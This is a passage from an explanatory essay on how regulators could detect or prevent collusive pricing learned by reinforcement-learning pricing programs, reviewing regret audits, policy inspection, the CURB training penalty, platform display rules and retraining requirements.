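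Glad's advice to companies shows how little current enforcement addresses this problem. He told them to find out what data their pricing tools use, where the outputs go, and whether the tools pool competitors' non-public information. A firm could check all of this, find nothing wrong, and still be running a program that had learned to keep prices high.

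## How could a regulator test for learned collusion or prevent it?

A regulator could look for learned collusion in the prices a firm has charged, the policy its program has learned, or the way the program works. It could also try to prevent high prices by changing the market or the learning process. Some of these remedies work only if punishment keeps prices up, while others make high prices harder to sustain whatever caused them.

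### Auditing a seller's regret

A competing seller charges roughly the best price it can, given what its rivals charge. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) base a test on this idea in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. They measure a seller's swap regret, which they call calibrated regret, and treat the seller as non-collusive if this regret falls towards zero. The calculation takes the rival's prices as given, so it ignores the threat of retaliation. A seller that keeps its price high to avoid a price war therefore has high regret, and so does one that never discovered that undercutting would raise its profit.

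Both papers on this audit use the same market. Two sellers have unit costs of 0.10 and 0.20. Each customer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1, and buys the one that offers the larger surplus, if either does. With prices in steps of 0.05, the competitive prices are 0.50 and 0.55. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, let two Q-learning programs without memory play this game for a million rounds, and they usually settled at 0.60 and 0.65. With its rival at 0.65, the first seller has these options:

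| First seller's price | Share of customers | Profit if its cost is 0.10 | Profit if its cost is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.439 | 0.1755 | 0.1097 |
| 0.55 | 0.389 | 0.1749 | 0.1166 |
| **0.60 (charged)** | 0.339 | 0.1694 | 0.1186 |
| 0.65 | 0.289 | 0.1588 | 0.1155 |

At its true cost of 0.10, the seller would earn 0.006 more per round by charging 0.50 instead of 0.60, so its regret is 0.006.

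An auditor can't fill in such a table directly, because nobody observes how much would have sold at the other prices. The audit therefore needs a record of each round's price, the quantity sold, and the probability the program assigned to each possible price. It does not need the source code, the rival's prices or a demand function. The refined version has four steps.

1. The auditor estimates sales at every price. If the program charged a price that it had a 2% chance of choosing and sold 0.3 units, the auditor records 0.3/0.02 = 15 for that round, and zero for that price in rounds when the program charged something else. These figures average out to the right answer. If the program had no chance of charging a price, the auditor assumes it would have sold as much as the next lower price the program might have charged. If there is no such price, the auditor assumes that every customer would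 have bought.
2. For each price the seller used, the auditor finds the replacement that would have added the most profit, then sums these gains.
3. The auditor repeats the calculation for every cost the regulator considers plausible and keeps the lowest result.
4. The auditor adds a margin for statistical error. The seller passes if the total is at most 2r, where r is the regret the regulator is willing to tolerate.

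The generous sales estimates in the first step make the regret "pessimistic". They put the burden of proof on the seller, and even a seller that competes perfectly can fail. Suppose the first seller always charges the competitive price of 0.50 against a rival at 0.55 and earns 0.16 per round. The auditor has no evidence about other prices, so it assumes that every customer would have bought at 0.45, for a profit of 0.35. The seller's pessimistic regret is then 0.19, which is too high to pass. To pass, the seller has to experiment with other prices.

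Given enough data, a seller will very probably pass if its pessimistic regret at its true cost is at most r, and very probably fail if its pessimistic regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost. If both sellers have low swap regret at their true costs, they are close to competing, which in the usual logit market means prices near the Nash price. But a test result applies only to the records tested, not to the algorithm in general. Hartline and colleagues describe a seller who flips a coin to choose between a collusive program and a non-collusive one, and who passes if the coin selects the non-collusive one.

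A test based on external regret would be easier to pass, but it would miss some collusion. In an example from the 2024 paper, one seller can recognise customers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, while its rival always charges 0.66. No single price for all customers would earn the seller more, so it has no external regret. But it would earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so it does have swap regret.

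### How sellers could pass with high prices

The audit's main weakness, shown in the last column of the table, is that its result depends on the cost the regulator assumes. If the first seller's cost were 0.25, or anything between about 0.21 and 0.31, its price of 0.60 would be the best available and its regret would be zero. In the simulated records, Hartline and colleagues estimated a regret of about 0.012 at the true cost and 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a pass mark of 0.006, the seller would pass if the regulator considered 0.30 plausible.

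The problem is just as serious in the logit market. Two firms that both charge 1.77, about the level Q-learning usually reaches, would have zero regret if their unit cost were 1.34 instead of 1. A regulator would have to know enough about their costs to rule out the higher figure. Hartline and colleagues suggest requiring software vendors to log the cost each client enters. But a firm could enter a false cost, so someone would have to compare the logs with its accounts.

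The amount of data needed is a bigger obstacle. The number of rounds that guarantees a reliable result is

$$T \geq 2\log\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\left(\frac{k\,\bar{p}}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{m}+1\right)^2,$$

where k is the number of prices, p̄ the highest price, α the accepted chance of error and m the smallest probability the program gives to any price it might charge. The simulated programs had 19 prices and experimented in 1% of rounds, so m was about 1/1,900. With r = 0.003 and α = 5%, the formula gives about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ rounds. Even a seller that always priced at random would need about 280 billion.

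After a million rounds, the error margin in the fourth step would be about 150. No seller in this market can earn even 1 per round, so every seller would fail the audit. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is large and recommend the audit for online markets with very frequent sales, but at this level of precision it would be unusable there too. The audit clearly defines competitive pricing, but it needs a much more efficient statistical test before a regulator could enforce it.

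### Inspecting the trained policies

Sales records show only how a program behaved in the situations that arose. A regulator with access to the trained policies could also test how they would respond to other prices. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, propose that authorities query a frozen copy of each policy for its price in every possible state, through a disclosure rule or a test environment. This requires neither the source code nor the training data.

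Such queries can be combined with the tests that researchers have used on Q-learning. A sensible order starts with the cheapest steps:

| Step | What the inspector does | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Verify** | Freezes both policies and checks that they match the prices the firms actually charged | Live policies and price records |
| **2. Map** | Asks for each policy's price in every state and traces where prices settle | Permission to query both policies |
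| **3. Compare** | Measures the settled prices against the Nash and monopoly prices | Estimates of demand and costs |
| **4. Force deviations** | Makes each firm in turn cut its price for one round, several rounds and permanently, then does the same with price rises | As in steps 2 and 3 |
| **5. Find the best reply** | Calculates the most profitable plan against each frozen policy, or trains a new program to look for one | As in steps 2 and 3, plus computing time |
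| **6. Change partners** | Pairs each policy with policies from separate training runs | The firms' training software, or other trained policies |

If prices are high and even the best reply earns nothing extra, punishment is a credible explanation. If a short price cut loses money but a longer plan is profitable, the policies fit the pattern that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found in nearly all their Q-learning pairs. If neither firm reacts to a price cut, something other than punishment is keeping prices up. The last step shows whether a policy would keep prices high against other rivals or only against the one it trained with. All six steps need both firms' policies, which competitors should not show each other, so the regulator has to collect them.

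For the second step, Eschenbaum and Meylahn developed a quick screen that needs no information about demand or costs. They draw each state as a point, with an arrow to the state that follows it. If two programs compete, most arrows lead straight to the final prices. If the programs punish price cuts, many paths first pass through a state with low prices. The screen counts how many states reach the final prices through the same intermediate state. In a game with three prices and nine states, this count was 1 in every competitive equilibrium and between 5 and 8 in every fully collusive one.

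Eschenbaum and Meylahn then applied the screen to 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs with fifteen prices and various discount factors. Its score had a correlation of 0.67 with the profit gain. The screen is useful for deciding which firms to investigate, but it leaves more than half of the variation in profit gain unexplained and has no established cutoff. They stress that a high score is not a finding of collusion. The screen also misses grim-trigger strategies, because under them most paths lead to permanently low prices.

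Inspection is easiest for small tables. If two firms each have fifteen prices, extending the memory from one round to ten raises the number of states from 225 to about 3 × 10²³. The inspector would have to sample them and might miss the states in which punishment occurs. A firm could also keep its program learning, so that the frozen copy soon goes out of date, or let it use information that the inspector doesn't have.

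### Prohibiting algorithms with specified properties

In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), Joseph Harrington proposed a way to outlaw collusion by programs that set prices without human intervention. Hartline and colleagues describe the proposal as a legal ban on pricing algorithms with certain properties. Courts can examine a program directly, unlike a manager's intention to collude.

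Authorities could test a pricing program for a prohibited property by reading its code or by running it on simulated inputs. If the property is clear enough to check directly, the ban could work as a per se rule, which makes a practice illegal whatever its effects. Otherwise, courts could apply the rule of reason and weigh the program's effects in its particular market.

Hartline and colleagues doubt that reviewing a pricing program's code or testing it on simulated inputs would work well. Code reviews require expensive experts and could expose trade secrets, and a neural network's code reveals little about how the network behaves. Simulated inputs can cover only a small share of the situations a program will encounter. A firm could also design its program to behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines.

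Choosing the property is also difficult. A ban on lowering prices in response to a rival's price cut would prohibit ordinary competition, since a firm's best price usually falls when its rival's does. The law would have to target price cuts deeper than is profitable in the current round, and identifying those requires an estimate of demand. Even then, it would miss programs that charge high prices without punishing rivals.

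### Removing the punishment

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, September 2026) proposed CURB, a method that changes how the programs learn by penalising them for responding to a rival's price cuts. The program compares how often it charges each price after a cut and after no cut. Half the sum of the absolute differences between these frequencies is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the program behaves the same way in both cases and 1 if it never charges the same price in both. CURB multiplies this distance by a penalty strength, λ, and subtracts the result from the program's profit in every round.

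Suppose a program charges 1.925 while its rival does the same, and 1.473 after a price cut. The distance is 1, so with λ = 0.2 the program loses 0.2 in every round, even if nobody cuts a price. This penalty reduces its monopoly profit from 0.337 to 0.137, which is less than the 0.223 it could earn at the Nash price without a penalty. The two options are equally good when λ is about 0.11. This fits the experiments, in which a λ of 0.05 had little effect, 0.10 reduced collusion somewhat, and 0.2 brought prices close to the Nash price.

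The penalty alone could leave both programs charging the monopoly price whatever the other does. CURB therefore also gives each program invented rounds in which it undercuts its rival and the rival does not retaliate. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and the invented rounds alone had almost no effect.

The table shows the results for two Q-learning programs, along with those for two rules that a platform could use to steer customers.

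| Training condition | First firm's price | Second firm's price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No intervention** | 1.81 | 1.82 | 0.88 |
| **CURB, λ = 0.2** | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.003 |
| **CURB, λ = 0.5** | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.002 |
| **Platform favours low current prices** | 1.45 | 1.72 | 0.07 |
| **Platform also considers past prices** | 1.52 | 1.57 | 0.04 |

CURB also brought the profit gain close to zero with three sellers when λ was 0.5, and it substantially reduced collusion between DQN programs.

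The mathematical guarantee is narrower than these results. It covers two sellers and rules out only collusion that depends on punishment. It also requires λ to exceed the range of one-round profits, about 0.34 on the usual price grid, so it does not cover the experiment with λ = 0.2. No theorem covers the invented rounds, although they are needed to bring prices down to the Nash level.

A firm would have little reason to install CURB, since it lowers profits by design, so a regulator would have to require it and check that firms used it during training. The invented rounds also need a demand formula, which the experiment supplied but a real firm would have to estimate. The penalty could also discourage useful reactions, such as following a rival's price down when costs fall across the industry.

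A simpler way to prevent punishment is to ban programs from using rivals' prices, since a program cannot respond immediately to a price cut it doesn't see. Hiding the rival's price worked for Q-learning in some of the experiments by Deng and colleagues, but made little difference to DQN or PPO.

A ban on using rivals' prices in pricing algorithms could raise prices. Firms would have to leave the rival's price out of their demand estimates, the omission that led to high prices in Baek and colleagues' model. They would also lose the information that Asker and colleagues' most competitive programs relied on. Firms could also get around the ban by inferring rivals' prices from their own sales.

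Limits on confidential data, like those imposed on RealPage, would not affect two programs that each learn from public prices. According to DLA Piper (2026), the November 2025 judgment against RealPage requires the company to use only historical data at least 12 months old and to report only statewide figures. A court-appointed monitor supervises the company.

### Making price cuts more rewarding

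A platform such as Amazon can make undercutting more profitable by showing cheaper sellers to more customers. Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest studied such rules in 2023. Suppose two sellers in the logit market both charge 1.77, and the platform shows each customer only the cheaper one, choosing at random if their prices are equal. A seller that cuts its price slightly doubles its sales. Without the rule, even the most profitable price cut would raise its profit by only about 10%. The rule makes high prices harder to sustain, whether they come from punishment or from too little experimentation.

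The rule also gives customers less choice. At a price of 1.77, about 83% of customers buy when they can see both products, but only 71% buy when they see one. The rule therefore helps customers only if prices fall far enough. Sellers could also adapt by taking turns as the cheaper one while both keep their prices high. A rule based on past prices could make this harder, for example by letting a seller that cuts its price keep its prominent position for several rounds.

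The platform results in the table are weaker evidence than they look because they don't measure how well each rule works while it is in force. Sivachandran and Paleja trained the programs under each rule, then lifted the rule and measured the programs' prices in the ordinary logit market. The low profit gains show only that the programs still competed after the rule was lifted. Sivachandran and Paleja also cite 2022 work by Brero and colleagues in which the platform uses reinforcement learning to find its own rule. All these remedies need a platform with enough control over what customers see, so they would not help with petrol stations or independent online shops.

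### Limiting how often prices change

The law-review article *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms Consumer Harm and Regulatory Response* (2022) points out that many online markets are not close to perfect competition, although fast reactions to rivals' prices were expected to bring them there. One reason may be that some online retailers change prices faster than others, as Brown and MacKay found, which leaves slow sellers with little to gain from a price cut. Requiring all sellers to change prices at the same times would remove this difference in speed, whether or not their pricing programs punish price cuts.

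A limit on price changes would also slow learning. If firms could change prices only once a day, the 50,000 rounds that Frick's SAC programs needed would take 137 years. Firms could avoid part of this delay by training in a simulation or pooling data from many products.

Limiting how often firms can change prices would do little to weaken the threat of punishment. If firms set prices daily and the interest rate is 5% a year, the discount factor is about 0.9999, far above the 0.39 needed to sustain the monopoly price in the logit market. The limit could also be costly where demand changes quickly or stock expires, as with hotel rooms and airline seats. Firms could also get around it by changing discounts or delivery fees instead of listed prices.

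### Requiring a competitive learning rule

Regulators could require pricing programs to use learning rules that lead to competitive prices. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) recommends requiring that swap regret fall to zero, which would let firms choose how to achieve this. According to Hartline and colleagues, Chassang and Ortner proposed in 2023 that firms attach a "pricing wrapper" to their existing program so that the combination has no regret. Nisan and Zerah offer a broader class of rules that would also qualify. This remedy targets high prices whatever sustains them, because a program that keeps charging well above its best reply breaks the rule.

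A no-swap-regret requirement has to apply to every seller, since a rival with a fixed pricing rule can lead a no-swap-regret algorithm to charge more. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that this outcome can be stable even when both firms are free to choose any algorithm, because neither would earn more by switching.

Hartline and colleagues answer that the firm with the fixed rule would fail their audit, and it would if the regulator knew the firm's costs. In the earlier logit example, the firm that always charges 1.64 against a rival at 1.545 gives up about 0.017 per round, or 7% of its profit. But if the regulator considers a unit cost of 1.24 plausible, the firm's regret at that cost is zero and both firms pass. A regulator would also have to audit firms that use no algorithm, since any firm can set a fixed price without one.

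These rules would also exclude some useful programs. Nisan and Zerah's class leaves out programs that accept a lower profit now to earn more later, such as one that saves airline seats for late bookings or one that sets low prices to attract a new shop's first customers.

### Separating the programs from their partners

Since trained programs often coordinate only with the rival they trained against, a regulator could encourage competitors to use different algorithms, or require them to retrain their programs regularly from new random starting points. Both measures disrupt whatever pattern the two programs have settled into, so they could weaken collusion even if the programs never punish price cuts.

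Having competing firms use different algorithms does not reliably prevent collusion on its own. In the experiments by Sravon and colleagues, average profit gains for mixed pairs ranged from −0.06 to 0.50. Firms would also have an incentive to choose whichever algorithm works best against their rival's, which could still lead to high prices.

The evidence for changing partners is stronger. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired Q-learning programs that had stopped learning with new partners, the average price index fell by 80%. Programs that keep learning can coordinate again, but this takes more than a year if they set prices hourly, so an order to retrain them every year might keep interrupting the process.

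A regulator can't assign a petrol station new competitors, so in practice it would have to order at least one firm to discard its trained policy. That firm would lose what its program had learned about customers and pay for a new period of experiments. The firm could avoid much of this by saving the old policy, or by training the new one in a simulation against a model of its rival. The order would also do little about programs that charge high prices whoever their rival is.

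### Why naming approved algorithms is not enough

A rule such as "use PPO, not SAC" would be easy to write and check, but it might not prevent collusion, because the results depend on more than the algorithm. Deng and colleagues present PPO as one of the more competitive algorithms. In the logit duopoly, PPO had a profit gain near zero in their experiments but above 0.80 in Frick's, while SAC averaged about 0.3 in both.

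A firm using PPO can still choose the permitted prices, the length of training, the learning rate, the information the program receives and what it is trained to maximise. The firm could, for example, reward an approved algorithm for its rival's market share, as Grondin and colleagues did with DQN. A regulator would therefore have to test each firm's trained program in conditions close to the firm's own market, and repeat the test after any major change to the program or its rivals.
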